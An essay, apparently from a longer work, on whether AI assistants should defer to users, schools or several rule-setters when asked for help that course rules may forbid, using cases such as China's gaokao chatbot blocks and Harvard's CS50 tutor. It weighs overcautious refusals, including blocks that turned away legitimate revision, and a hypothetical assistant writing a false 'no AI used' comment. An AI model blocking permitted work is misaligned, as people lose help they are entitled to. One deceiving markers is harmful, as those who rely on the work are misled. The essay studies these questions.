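Sarah Elaine Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, thinks policing AI-assisted writing will soon seem outdated. In a 2023 article on what she calls "postplagiarism", she predicted that writing jointly with AI will become normal, that trying to work out where the human part ends will be pointless, and that older definitions of plagiarism will no longer apply. She also held that people can give up control over what a tool writes but not responsibility for it, and that crediting sources will still matter.

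If writing with AI is as ordinary as using a spellchecker, a request for a draft is no evidence of bad intent, which supports deferring to the user. Eaton also places responsibility on the person who uses the text, as user deference does.

It doesn't follow that the user may set the rules. Calculators became ordinary decades ago, but some mathematics exams still forbid them because the examiner wants to know whether the candidate can do the sum without one. Even if the prediction about how most people will write is right, a lecturer's ban still applies in the meantime. Eaton's insistence on responsibility and credit also offers little support to a student who wants to hide the assistant's part.

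The linguist Naomi Baron is much more worried about the same future. In *Who Wrote This?* (2023) she argues that people work out what they think by writing, and that those who leave it to AI risk losing both the skill and their own voice. If she is right, Eaton's hybrid writing may become normal and still leave people worse off. Experiments on learning can partly establish how large the loss is. But the loss falls on the writer, so someone who favors deferring to the user can share all of Baron's worries and still hold that an adult may take the risk. Baron's argument is a good reason for an assistant to mention what the student might lose, but it justifies a refusal only if one also accepts hard paternalism.

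### When other people pay

The electrician is free to neglect his own education in leadership theory, but that freedom doesn't obviously extend to his grade, because other people rely on the grade. Suppose a master's programme admits the twenty applicants with the best average marks. A student who had an assistant write five of her essays may take the place of someone who wrote his own and never agreed to that risk.

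One reply, that the student who cheated is to blame, is true, but it doesn't give the other applicant his place back. It also doesn't clear everyone else, since on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity a helper can be partly to blame for a wrong that is mainly another person's. OpenAI tells users that its rules are no substitute for professional duties or ethical obligations, which puts the duty on users but doesn't show that the company has none.

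A better reply is that the university can protect the applicant more effectively than the assistant can, by holding supervised exams or questioning students about their essays. Those measures catch people whichever tool they used, while an assistant that refuses may only send the student to another assistant.

Defenders can also argue that refusing everyone mostly affects innocent users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people ask for an essay without giving a reason, ten of them would break a rule with it, and a refusal makes four of those ten give up. The refusal prevents four breaches but also turns away ninety people who would have broken no rule. This reasoning holds as long as rule-breakers are a small share of those who ask. It fails when the request itself mentions a ban. Of 100 people who say that their course forbids the help, perhaps 95 would break a rule with it, so a refusal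 would turn away very few innocent users.

### When the user gets the rule wrong

Leaving the decision to users assumes that they know the rules, and students often don't. A student at Carnegie Mellon who ran his assignment through DeepL didn't know it would change his wording. An honest mistake like that can lead to a misconduct hearing for the student, but the assistant that went along with it faces no penalty.

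Defenders can reply that although the student may have misread the syllabus, the assistant would usually be a worse judge of what it allows, because it hasn't read it. If she pastes it in, they can check the wording together. The assistant doesn't have to obey the pasted policy as an instruction, but it can learn from it what the course allows.

Leaving the decision to the user works as long as the assistant can still warn her. A student who doesn't know that her course bans AI help hasn't really decided to break the rule, and warning her about the risk still leaves the choice to her. But if every request for a paragraph comes back with a note about academic integrity, people writing for work will be annoyed and students will stop reading the notes, so the assistant should save them for requests that look like graded work.

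### Deferring on facts and deferring on values

A student who wants help might tell the assistant "my teacher allows this" or "this rule is silly." The first is a factual claim, which the assistant should believe to the extent that the student is likely to know the teacher's rule and report it honestly. The second suggests only that there is a rule and that the student thinks it is a bad one. To act on it, the assistant has to accept that the student is entitled to set the rule aside.

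People can fairly easily tell a claim that someone granted an exception from an objection to the rule itself. A hotel receptionist may take a guest's word that a colleague promised her a late checkout, but still charge a guest who says that late fees are absurd.

An assistant that takes the user's word on facts goes wrong when the user lies or is mistaken, but better evidence can correct the error. For example, an email from the lecturer would settle whether the lecturer allows AI-written code. Evidence like this can't settle whether a student may ignore a rule she finds silly, because that is a question about authority. Where the user does have the authority, the assistant should defer to the user's values too. If a hobbyist thinks learning regular expressions, the compact notation for searching text, is a waste of time, the assistant should simply give him the expression he asked for.

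Some statements fall in between. "My teacher won't mind" is a guess about what the teacher would say, so it is weaker than a report of permission. "The ban covers essays, not code" is an interpretation of a rule, which the assistant can judge if it sees the rule's text. "Everyone does it" contains a factual claim that matters under Green's definition of cheating, even though it sounds like an excuse.

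Most of the arguments for deferring to the user support deferring only on facts. Users know their setting better than the assistant does, and people in very different positions make the same request. These are reasons to believe what users say about their situation. The right to choose one's own education does support deferring to users on values, but only for the part of the work that concerns nobody else.

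### The exchange student under user deference

In the silent version, the exchange student pastes the timetable function and asks for a fix, and the assistant writes one. OpenAI gives a nearly identical example, in which a user who pastes code and failing tests is probably hoping for a repair. The assistant can add a sentence on why the function puts 00:10 before 23:50, which helps a learner and takes a professional two seconds to read.

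In the permission version, the assistant believes the student and writes the repair. If the student has the home university's policy in mind, the repair breaks the host course's rule, and the student will bear the consequences. The assistant could reduce that risk by first saying that it assumes the course that marks the program allows AI-written code. OpenAI suggests that a model should often state an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question. Here, stating the assumption would point out the detail the student may have overlooked without accusing them of anything.

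The custom version splits the position in two. An assistant that defers only on facts accepts that the course forbids AI-written code and that the student's classmates use it anyway. Nobody with authority over the assignment has given permission to use it, so the assistant explains the error, which the course allows, and leaves the student to fix it. The assistant also has reason to doubt that "everyone" uses AI-written code, because an exchange student may know six or seven people in the class, and the ones who work alone are the hardest to notice.

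An assistant that also defers to the user on values mentions the risk once and writes the repair. The October 2025 Model Spec supports the same response if "illicit" doesn't cover course rules. Now suppose the student also wants a comment at the top of the file saying that no AI was used. OpenAI tells its models not to mislead third parties by default, and that would include the lecturer. But this is a user-level default, which an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI leaves it to its usage policies to deal with people who use outputs to deceive others. A fully deferential assistant would therefore write the false comment too. Someone who defends deference but opposes writing the comment needs a reason that doesn't come from the user's own values, and the obvious one is that the lecturer relies on the comment.

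## The case for following schools, examiners and employers

A translation course and a tourism course at the same college might both ask students for a page of German. The translation lecturer wants to know whether students can turn English into German unaided, so machine translation would make the exercise worthless. The tourism lecturer wants a sensible hotel brochure and doesn't care how students produce the German. The lecturers know the difference because they designed the tasks, but an assistant that sees only a request for a page of German can't tell them apart.

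Under institution deference, the assistant follows the assessor's rules, even if the user finds them silly and the assistant's maker would have chosen different ones.

### What the assessor knows and answers for

People can tell from a mark what somebody can do only if they know the conditions under which the work was done. Seventy percent for a translation done alone means something different from seventy percent for one done with DeepL. Whoever limits the help therefore decides what the mark means, and it would be odd for a college to award the mark while a student or a software company decides its meaning.

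The assessor also bears the consequences of mistakes. If a college certifies translators who can't translate, employers stop trusting its diploma, and graduates who did their own work suffer too. The company that made the assistant loses nothing, and the student who used it may benefit.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate when people do better by following its directives than by trying to act on the underlying reasons themselves. He also held that such a directive replaces those reasons and shouldn't be weighed alongside them. A student deciding whether an AI outline would spoil an exercise will usually do better by following the lecturer's rule, because she wants a particular answer and hasn't seen the marking scheme. So will an assistant that knows even less about the course. Raz's account also limits the lecturer's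 authority, because a ban imposed out of spite doesn't help anyone act on good reasons.

An assistant's maker never enrolled in the course, so these arguments don't yet explain why the assistant should follow a rule addressed to the student. A private tutor hasn't signed the school's honour code either, but a decent one helping with a take-home exam will ask how much help the school allows, because the tutor's help is what would break the rule. The student has also usually accepted the rule by enrolling, so a tutor who follows it is holding her to her own commitment. That argument is weaker for a twelve-year-old, who has to go to school and didn't choose to accept its rules. For her, the case rests on what the teacher knows and is responsible for.

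Institution deference also answers a question that Anthropic's clause on "proper permission" leaves open, namely whose permission counts. It is the assessor's.

### How far written rules differ

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, the teacher Lance Eaton (2023), in *Syllabi Policies for AI Generative Tools*, began collecting course rules on AI from other teachers. (He is not the Sarah Elaine Eaton who wrote about postplagiarism.) The teachers volunteered their rules, and the collection's last update was in March 2024, so it can't show what is typical now. It does show how far apart colleagues can be:

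| Course | Rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Instructional design, University of Massachusetts Boston | No restrictions |
| Educational data mining, University of Pennsylvania | Any use, but students must acknowledge it |
| A course at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school | Students are expected to use AI, and some assignments require it |
| Digital interventions, College Unbound | Discouraged outside set tasks, and at most 25% of a student's work |
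| Creative writing, Salem State University | Forbidden and treated as plagiarism |

Another University of Pennsylvania policy in the collection allows students to use AI for brainstorming but forbids them to submit AI work as their own. A student there could face three different sets of rules. The University of Delaware's teaching centre offers its staff four ready-made statements, ranging from a full ban to free use with no acknowledgement.

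Some of these rules would be hard for an assistant to follow even if it had read them. Lance Eaton's own course has the 25% limit, but an assistant drafting one paragraph doesn't know how long the essay will be or what another tool has already written. A business course at Daemen University bans chatbots except under conditions the instructor explains in class, so part of the rule may exist only in students' notes. One course at the University of Queensland planned to have students and staff write the agreement on AI together.

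Rules on AI use differ between courses mostly because the courses teach different things. A teacher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who bans AI writing software told students that integrity rules vary by class and that his were tied to the aims of a writing course. On the view that AI assistants should defer to institutions, this variety is a reason to follow local rules, since any single rule would defeat the purpose of some courses.

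University-wide AI policies look more alike than the rules of individual courses. In "Generative AI in higher education" (2025), Jin, Yan and colleagues compared the policies and guidelines of 40 universities in six world regions. They found a shared emphasis on academic integrity, training for staff and students, and assessments that are harder to hand over to AI, but comprehensive policy frameworks were often missing. A student who wants to know whether AI may write one function in a programming assignment will rarely find the answer in such a policy and has to check the course's rules.

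National authorities sometimes set rules too. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reported that China's education ministry had told schools to start training AI talent early but had said students should not use AI-generated content as answers in homework and tests. Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, quotes a Shanghai English teacher who thinks it acceptable to have AI polish an essay, and a scholar whose Australian university lets undergraduates do the same if they declare it. These two accounts are closer to each other than the Salem State and Boston courses are, even though they come from very different school systems. Whether people's attitudes to cheating differ between countries is a separate question from what their institutions' written rules are.

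Employers' rules vary just as much. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, asked job applicants not to use AI in their applications, because it wanted to judge their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". That July it relaxed the rule. Candidates could use Claude to refine a CV or cover letter they had drafted themselves, but had to do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company said otherwise.

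By contrast, Canva, an Australian design software company, announced in June 2025 that it expected candidates for many of its engineering jobs to use tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude in technical interviews. Its old questions were too easy with these tools, so it replaced them with vaguer, more complex problems that let interviewers watch how a candidate directs and corrects the AI.

If someone applies to Canva and Anthropic in the same week, AI help that Canva wants to see would break Anthropic's rule. The rules differ because the two employers are testing different skills. A standard based on the applicant's country or values couldn't explain the difference, since those are the same for both applications.

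### China's entrance exam

AI companies have sided with an examiner on a national scale in the case of China's college entrance exam, the gaokao. According to Ding, about 13.4 million students took it in 2025, and the score is often their only way to impress a university. Shan reports that the education ministry treats carrying a phone into the exam room as cheating, even if it is switched off.

The worry about photo-based help is older than chatbots. In June 2021, a candidate in Hubei province was caught searching for answers during an exam with Xiaoyuan Souti, an app that finds solutions to photographed homework questions. According to *Chinese regulators suspend homework answer search apps* (Lee, 2021), the company said it had reported the case and had not answered the student. That August, two other firms announced they would drop the search feature, and regulators suspended apps of this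 kind by the end of the year.

In June 2025 the big chatbots did something similar for a few days. During exam hours, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped recognising photos and told users that this was to keep the exam fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised other pictures but wouldn't answer questions about a photographed test paper. Qwen told users that the service was frozen during exam hours, while Doubao said only that the picture did not comply with the rules. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that Doubao would still identify an ordinary landscape, whereas Kimi gave the same refusal to any image.

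The blocks returned in 2026. On the first morning of the exam, 伍 and 霍 tested them outside a school in Shenzhen for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, 2026). They sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed for fairness and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, the same screenshot failed to upload, with a notice that its content was unacceptable. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also declined.

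A mock paper is practice material, so the companies were blocking legitimate revision as well as cheating. They had little choice, because they can't compare a photo with an exam that is still secret.

Reports disagree about which other functions were suspended. 王 (2026), in *大厂AI，激战高考*, found that people could still chat in text and have photos of scenery or food identified. 申 (2026), in *高考AI“限时静音”背后*, a commentary on a state-run news site, lists essay generation among the suspended functions. A geometry problem with a diagram is slow to type, but an essay topic may take only a sentence or two, so if text chat worked normally, a candidate with a hidden phone could still have asked for an essay.

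### Who asked for the blocks

It is hard to find anyone who ordered these limits. The newspaper Red Star News asked several companies about them on 26 May 2026, less than two weeks before the exam, and City News Service reported the answers. A Doubao representative said that photo-based problem-solving would be suspended but that official notices had not arrived. Baidu had received no directive and made no commitment. An iFlytek representative had no concrete instructions either, but expected some limit on all the major models.

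Three days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the main platforms would all apply "special controls" to exam-related features during exam hours, and that homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict their answers, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). 申 calls this self-discipline by the industry. NTU's *It’s time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a Singaporean commentary on the previous year's blocks, also calls those blocks voluntary, but notes that many people saw them as coordinated.

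The Chinese government had made its wishes on exam cheating clear without naming chatbots. In January 2026, the Ministry of Education (教育部, 2026) told provincial authorities to clean up exam-related content online and to act against phone cheating and the sale of cheating equipment. The ministry, the internet regulator and the police later held a joint meeting on exam security and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating.

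The companies probably acted without a published order but knew what the authorities wanted. "Voluntary" also means less in a country whose regulators had already suspended a whole class of homework apps. This doesn't weaken the case for deferring to institutions, which never depended on an order, just as a tutor who knows a school's rule would follow it without waiting to be told.

### The people who weren't sitting the exam

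The blocks on AI tools during China's gaokao exams did not affect honest candidates, who were in exam halls without phones. They did affect other honest people, many of them university students with their own work to do. According to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025), these students did most to publicise the first year's restrictions, because the companies made no official statements. One user of the social network Weibo insulted the candidates, complained about no longer being able to upload pictures to DeepSeek, and announced a return to ChatGPT.

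The harm was small for most users because the restriction lasted only a few hours a day for a few days, but it was greater for a student who had her own exam the next morning. The examiner's rule didn't require companies to stop people from identifying a plant, so they could reduce the harm by copying Doubao, which still handled images of landscapes, instead of Kimi, which rejected every image.

Chinese internet users also argued about whether the blocks were needed. Asia Business Daily reports that exam centres already use signal jammers and AI systems that look for abnormal behaviour, so some people thought the blocks pointless. Others replied that hidden devices have become too good for the old methods. Shan quotes Xie Yongjiang, who heads an internet law institute in Beijing, as saying that AI could magnify the smallest loophole in an exam and that restricting it would "ensure absolute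 fairness". A block would not ensure absolute fairness if a candidate could still type in a question, but it can still be worthwhile.

Deferring to institutions works unusually well for the gaokao. Nearly everyone recognises the examiner's authority, the timetable is public, and no candidate has permission to use a chatbot in the hall. The companies never had to work out which rule applied to which user, so they could base their restrictions on the exam timetable. Coursework has no shared timetable, because thousands of teachers set it at different times under different rules.

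The same examiner does not object to AI in general. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), written with four other government bodies, calls for "intelligent learning companions" for students and for AI to help set and grade exams. The companies that turned off photo answers in June compete for candidates' attention before and after the exam. 王 describes candidates who used AI to find their weak points or produce practice questions on classical Chinese, and Tencent launched an AI adviser for choosing a university. An assistant that follows the examiner can therefore give students a great deal of help until the exam starts.

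### Instructions from the institution itself

A school that deploys its own AI assistant can put its rules in the assistant's standing instructions, rather than hope that an AI company will respect them.

In 2023, Harvard's introductory programming course, CS50, allowed students to use a chatbot built by its staff but forbade ChatGPT and similar tools. "Teaching CS50 with AI" (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot, which takes the form of a rubber duck, after the programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a toy duck. It explains code and guides students towards a solution, but the staff instructed it not to give them one.

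This removes most of the guesswork, because the duck is set up for a particular course. A student can't unlock a full answer by claiming that the lecturer has allowed it, because the lecturer's side wrote the instructions. The arrangement is also fairer than the gaokao blocks to people outside the course, who never use the duck.

Following a school's rules works best when the assistant serves one course at a time. A university that provides an education edition such as ChatGPT Edu to everyone may have a creative writing class that bans AI and a business class that requires it. Telling the assistant never to draft text would stop the business students from doing their homework, but without that instruction the writing teacher gets no support. The university would have to collect each lecturer's rule and apply it to the right conversations, or let lecturers set up their own AI tutors.

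Study modes look similar but give the institution less control. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025, and OpenAI launched a comparable one for ChatGPT that July. At launch, students could switch OpenAI's version off mid-conversation, and neither parents nor administrators could lock it on. A student who wants to learn gets a better tutor, but one who wants the answer can turn the mode off and get it. A mode that the student controls fits better with deferring to users than with deferring to institutions.

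Campus terms of use can also apply an institution's rules to AI use. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* forbid uses that violate the policies of the campus, the University of California or OpenAI. They don't name cheating, and their examples concern things like selling access keys or using the output to build a competing model. But a student who breaks a course rule would presumably violate campus policy, and therefore these terms.

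Like a company's own usage policy, these terms bind the student and not the model. But a university that finds a student guilty of misconduct can also take away her account, while an outside company would probably never hear about the case.

That power extends well beyond assessed work. UC Davis reserves the right to refuse the service to anyone for any reason, including a conflict with the campus's "Principles of Community". The reasons for trusting a lecturer on what an essay should test don't show that a university should decide what students may discuss with an assistant in their free time. A university that runs the assistant can restrict both help with assessed work and free-time conversations in the same set of instructions.

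### Laws against contract cheating

Some countries have acted against the suppliers of contract cheating, in which a third party produces work that a student submits as her own. They mainly targeted "essay mills", websites that sell finished assignments.

Ireland's 2019 law makes it a crime to do a student's assignment, sit an exam in the student's place or advertise such services, with a maximum penalty of a €100,000 fine and five years in prison. Australia passed a law in 2020 under which commercial suppliers face up to two years in prison. The UK's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 made it an offence in England, punishable by a fine, to commercially complete all or part of an assignment for a student in such a way that the student couldn't reasonably be said to have done it personally.

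Like Anthropic's clause on permission, these laws rely on someone else's rules. The institution that set the work decides whether the student had to do it alone, and the state backs that decision with law. If a lecturer lets students submit AI-written code, a supplier of such code isn't helping anyone evade the assignment.

All three laws predate ChatGPT and only partly fit it. Some of the wording applies, because an AI company is a commercial supplier whose product can complete an entire assignment. But legislators had in mind a business that receives an essay question, a deadline and a payment for that essay. The English law also protects a supplier who didn't know, and couldn't with reasonable diligence have known, what the work was for. A request to a general-purpose assistant for 800 words on the revolutions of 1848 usually doesn't reveal its purpose. The defence is weaker when the student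 has pasted in the assignment sheet, and a website that advertises undetectable AI essays for students would struggle to use it at all.

Evidence that the laws reduce cheating is scarce. The Australian regulator has used its powers most visibly, and in August 2022 it had internet providers block 40 of the most visited cheating websites. The blocks show that the regulator was active, but they may not have reduced cheating, because a blocked site can reopen under another address and students can ask a friend instead. In England the offence took effect in June 2022, and ChatGPT appeared five months later. If essay mills have lost English customers since then, the law may have driven them away, or students may have switched to free chatbots.

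### When the institution is silent

An assistant can't follow a rule that nobody has made, and some lecturers may not have updated their syllabus since 2021.

Institutions can solve part of this themselves by setting a default rule for courses that have none. One draft statement in Eaton's collection, from Middle Tennessee State University, prohibits AI generators "unless otherwise noted by the instructor". A default of free use with acknowledgement would work equally well. With either default, the assistant would need to know only the university, which students are more likely to mention than the wording of a syllabus.

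If there is no default either, deferring to institutions doesn't settle what the assistant should do, and supporters of this view have to take an answer from another one. The natural choice is to let the user decide, though the assistant might still refuse to help deceive the assessor.

If the exchange student doesn't mention the host lecturer's rule, a general-purpose assistant has no sign of it and would repair the code, as it would for any programmer. A tutor deployed by the host course would have followed its instructions to explain only why 00:10 comes before 23:50. The help the student gets therefore depends on which assistant they use. Supporters of institution deference can accept this difference to avoid treating every programmer as a student, but it means that their position has little effect in ordinary use until someone mentions a rule.

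### When the rule is unfair, or nobody keeps it

Green's definition of cheating requires a fair rule, and institutions sometimes make unfair ones. Suppose a lecturer bans all AI, and a blind student needs an assistant to describe the diagrams in an assignment. The lecturer didn't intend the ban to test eyesight. In many countries the university must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, so the lecturer's decision isn't final even within the university. An assistant that describes the diagrams follows the institution more faithfully than one that applies the ban literally.

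Or suppose an employer's "test" asks applicants to redesign a real client's website, unpaid and without AI. That employer is using its authority to get free labour. The AI ban does little to show how capable the applicants are, and Raz's argument gives nobody a reason to respect it.

These cases are easy because the rule plainly no longer has anything to do with assessment. Most complaints, though, are about rules that are merely old-fashioned or badly explained, such as a ban on AI spelling correction in a history essay. Under institution deference, the assistant should follow such a rule and help the student object to it. It can draft a polite email asking the lecturer to allow spelling correction, and can point out that the ban seems to have little to do with history. This will annoy a student whose essay is due in three hours, and the rule may still be a bad one. But if the assistant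 set aside every rule that a user could criticise persuasively, the rules would in effect apply only to students who didn't argue against them.

In the custom version, where the exchange student reports a ban that everyone ignores, institution deference means the assistant explains the error and leaves the student to fix it. The classmates don't mark the program, and they can't change the lecturer's rule by ignoring it. The answer would change if the lecturer had dropped the ban in practice, for instance by going over AI-written solutions in class and praising the best one, because whoever sets a rule can relax it by conduct as well as in writing.

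This is also what an assistant would do if it trusted users on facts but not on values. The two positions differ when no lie or competing applicant is involved and the rule serves only the student's own learning. For example, a lecturer may want students to do an ungraded exercise without AI. A defender of the user's choice would write the solution for an adult who asks, since nobody else relies on the result. Institution deference is harder to defend here because only half of the argument for following the lecturer applies: the lecturer designed the exercise and knows what it is for, but there is no mark for anyone to misread.

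### When two institutions disagree

In the permission version, the student claims that the rules allow the help. The home university's rules do allow it if the student discloses the repair, but the host course's rules do not.

Under institution deference, the host course's rule counts. The course's lecturer wrote the assignment, will mark the program and knows whether the point was to find the repair. The home university will rely on the mark, but it chose to accept the host's judgement, and it can refuse to count the credits if it dislikes how the course assesses programming. The assistant therefore only needs to ask whether the host course allows AI-written code. If the student says yes, the assistant should normally write the repair. Institution deference doesn't settle how much proof of the rule the assistant should demand, but the student is usually the best source available.

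Following the stricter rule would let the student satisfy both institutions, since an explanation of the bug breaks neither one's rules. But if the assistant always followed the strictest rule, anyone with a slight claim on the work could veto its help. A scholarship fund that disapproved of AI could override a lecturer who welcomed it, even though the fund never reads the code.

Sometimes two assessors have conflicting rules, and no answer satisfies both. Two universities might award a joint degree for a single thesis, one requiring students to use AI and submit a log of their prompts, the other treating any AI-written passage as misconduct. Both are assessors, since both will examine the thesis and put their names on the degree. The assistant can help the student write to both supervisors before she starts. If they don't answer, telling the assistant to follow the assessor doesn't settle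 which university's rules it should follow.

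## Legal pluralism and the case for weighing several sets of rules

The student with the joint thesis answers to two universities, and neither can overrule the other. *Legal Pluralism* (Merry, 1988) surveys research on situations like hers, in which two or more legal systems coexist in the same social field. The first researchers studied colonies, where European rulers added their own law to that of villages in Africa or New Guinea. From the late 1970s, others looked for coexisting legal systems in the United States and Europe, and counted the rules of factories, universities and families as well as those of courts.

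Under this approach, an AI assistant should find out which sets of rules apply to a piece of work and how much weight each deserves, rather than assume that one body has final authority over all work.

### How a study group makes rules

In *Law and Social Change*, the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore (1973) proposed studying the rules people live by between the state and the individual by looking at "semi-autonomous social fields". These are settings that can generate rules and get people to follow them, but that rules from the wider world can also affect.

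Moore's first example is the trade in expensive dresses in New York, where contractors' workshops sew dresses for firms that design and sell them. A union contract fixes wages and hours, but each design sells only at one moment in the season, so nobody could keep to the contract exactly and make a profit. When there is a rush, the workers exceed the permitted hours and the union's agent overlooks it. In return, the contractor gives him whiskey at Christmas and makes dresses for his wife that would cost about $300 each in a shop. No court would enforce these favours, but a contractor who stopped doing them would soon be out of business. Moore heard this from one informant with long experience of the trade, so it illustrates her idea more than it tests it.

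The official rule still matters in this story. The agent has something to trade only because he could enforce the contract if he chose to.

Five students on a programming course might run a group chat where they share fixes, credit whoever found the bug, and never post a complete solution. Nobody wrote these rules down, but a member who takes fixes and never offers any stops getting answers. If the lecturer has banned sharing, the ban affects the chat too, because every member knows that any of the others could report them. A teaching assistant who notices two nearly identical programs and says nothing is in much the same position as the union agent.

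Moore argues that the pressures that make people follow a group's own rules often also determine whether they follow the official ones. A new official rule therefore applies to people who already have obligations to each other, and it may have effects its makers never planned. In 1963 Tanzania abolished private ownership of land. Among the Chagga people of Mount Kilimanjaro, most families went on living where they had before, with the same rights. Anyone who wanted to sell an empty plot could put up a small building and sell that. But families whose ancestors had received land on loan used the new act to end their old duties to the lenders. Similarly, if a lecturer bans AI-written code, most of the class may carry on as before while one student uses the ban to settle a quarrel.

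### What Griffiths, Merry and Cover add

The legal scholar John Griffiths wrote the field's manifesto, "What Is Legal Pluralism?" (1986). He argued against "legal centralism", the belief that law is and should be the state's law alone, the same for everyone and run by a single set of institutions. He called it "a myth, an ideal, a claim, an illusion".

Griffiths also thought that lawyers used the word "pluralism" too loosely. As Merry explains, lawyers use it when a state applies different bodies of law to different groups, such as one family law for Muslims and another for Christians. All of those laws still depend on the state. Griffiths was more interested in people who live under several legal orders that don't belong to any single system.

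By this distinction, a creative writing course that bans AI and a business course that requires it are not an example of pluralism, because the university gave both lecturers the power to make their rules and can take it back. An assistant that follows every syllabus still treats the university as the only source of rules. The members of the group chat, however, never got their rules from the university. The exchange student's two universities are also independent of each other, though one has agreed to accept the other's marks.

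Merry notes that universities have their own written codes and tribunals, which sometimes copy the form of state law. She also warns against treating custom as old and fixed, so that an outsider only has to look it up. She discusses Francis Snyder's research on rice farmers in Senegal under French rule. Senegalese people who knew European languages explained local law to French officials, who accepted the versions that best fitted their own ideas about owning land. The colonial state thus helped to create a new "customary law".

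An assistant that learns about a class's customs from one student is in a similar position to those officials. The student may be sincere, but she is describing the custom because she wants the code, and she has little reason to mention classmates who dislike it.

In "Nomos and Narrative" (1983), the Yale law professor Robert Cover argued that communities constantly create law out of their shared stories and commitments, and that judges mostly choose among the many rival versions, declaring one valid and suppressing the rest. He called this "jurispathic", meaning that it kills law.

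Cover's main example was the 1983 Supreme Court decision against Bob Jones University, a religious institution that lost its tax exemption because it banned interracial dating. He had no sympathy for the ban, but he objected that the court relied on the tax agency's authority and on public policy instead of committing itself to a constitutional principle against subsidising racism. He thought a court that overrides a community's law owes a serious reason to that community and to the people the law hurts.

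Suppose the lecturer discovers the group chat and fails all five students for "collusion". The lecturer may be entitled to do so, but the students had a rule against posting complete solutions and a rule about giving credit. By failing everyone for collusion, the lecturer treats a member who kept both rules the same as one who broke both.

### Berman's ways of handling a conflict

These writers help an assistant see that a classmate's expectations and a lecturer's ban are both rules of some kind, but they don't tell it what to do when the two conflict. The legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman offers more help with that. In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007), he argues that conflict between overlapping systems is unavoidable and may even be desirable, partly because it is a source of alternative ideas. He therefore looks for procedures that manage conflicts without pretending to abolish them.

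The margin of appreciation is the room an international court gives national authorities to apply a common standard in their own way. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's seizure of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex, although the book circulated freely in much of Europe. An AI company could similarly require everywhere that students not deceive the people who mark their work, and let each university decide whether a comment in the code is enough disclosure.

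Subsidiarity means leaving a decision at the most local level that can handle it. A lecturer can decide whether AI may write a sorting function in week three, but can't decide alone what evidence a misconduct panel needs, because students on other courses will face the same panel.

Judges also use choice-of-law rules to decide whose law applies when a case involves several countries. An English court may settle a contract dispute by French law because the parties chose it, even if the judge doesn't think French law is better. Colonial courts had to decide which group's law to apply to whom, and Merry reports that educated Africans resented being judged under African law when Europeans were not. An assistant that picked a student's rules by nationality would deserve the same resentment. The exchange student's program belongs to a particular course, and the course is a better guide to which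 rules apply than the student's nationality.

Berman wants decision-makers to recognise that several communities may have a legitimate claim over the same act, to look for ways to reconcile their norms, and to defer to other communities where possible. When they can't defer because a norm is violent, repressive or deeply illiberal, they should at least explain why.

Looking for a way to follow both universities' rules before choosing between them makes the conflict over the joint thesis easier to resolve. The student could ask an assistant to criticise her drafts, log those prompts for the university that requires AI, and write every passage herself to satisfy the other. This fails only if the university requiring AI insists that some of the text be AI-generated, in which case her supervisors have to settle the conflict.

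### Donaldson and Dunfee's priority rules

Business ethicists faced a related problem with companies that work across borders. An expensive gift may be ordinary courtesy in one country and a bribe in another. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed integrative social contracts theory for such cases in a 1994 article and their book *Ties That Bind* (1999).

Donaldson and Dunfee's theory has two levels. The first is an imagined contract that all rational people would accept, which lets communities set many of their own norms. The second consists of the real, mostly informal agreements within communities such as a firm, a profession or an industry. Freeman and Harris (2009) explain that the theory is meant to avoid relativism by keeping some large principles fixed while local norms vary and change within a "moral free space". Donaldson and Dunfee call the fixed principles hypernorms. They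 didn't draw up a complete list, but they suggested that agreement among many religions, philosophies and legal traditions is one sign of a hypernorm.

A local norm has to meet several conditions before it binds anyone. Members must have consented to the community's arrangements and be able to leave. Most of them must approve of following the norm and disapprove of breaking it, and well over half must follow it most of the time. The norm must also be compatible with the hypernorms.

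Two norms can pass all of these tests and still conflict. Donaldson and Dunfee offer six rules of thumb for such cases:

1. If a transaction stays within one community and does no serious harm to outsiders, that community's norms apply.
2. If a community has its own norm for settling conflicts of this kind, use it, again provided that it does no serious harm to outsiders.
3. The larger or more global the community behind a norm, the more priority the norm has.
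4. Norms that are essential to the economic environment of the transaction take priority over norms that might damage it.
5. If several norms conflict, a pattern of agreement among them is a reason to prefer the norm that fits the pattern.
6. Precise norms ordinarily take priority over vaguer ones.

Donaldson and Dunfee don't rank the six rules, so two people could use the same list and reach different answers. They also had managers in mind, and the fourth rule in particular needs some adapting before it can be applied to homework.

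### The exchange student, step by step

The assistant first lists who sets rules for the timetable program. The host course forbids an AI-written repair, the home university allows one with disclosure, and the classmates accept it either way.

It then asks which of them has a stake in the work. The host lecturer will mark the program, and the home university will count the mark towards a degree. The classmates also have a stake, because those who share fixes gain from the custom and those who work alone may look worse by comparison. It excludes any body that will never rely on the program.

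The next step is to check each set of rules against hypernorms, the limits that hold everywhere. The most relevant candidate is that people shouldn't deceive those who rely on their work. Neither university's rule conflicts with it, but the classmates' custom partly does, because it accepts an undisclosed repair that the lecturer will take for the student's own. The assistant therefore sets that part of the custom aside, whatever the class thinks of it.

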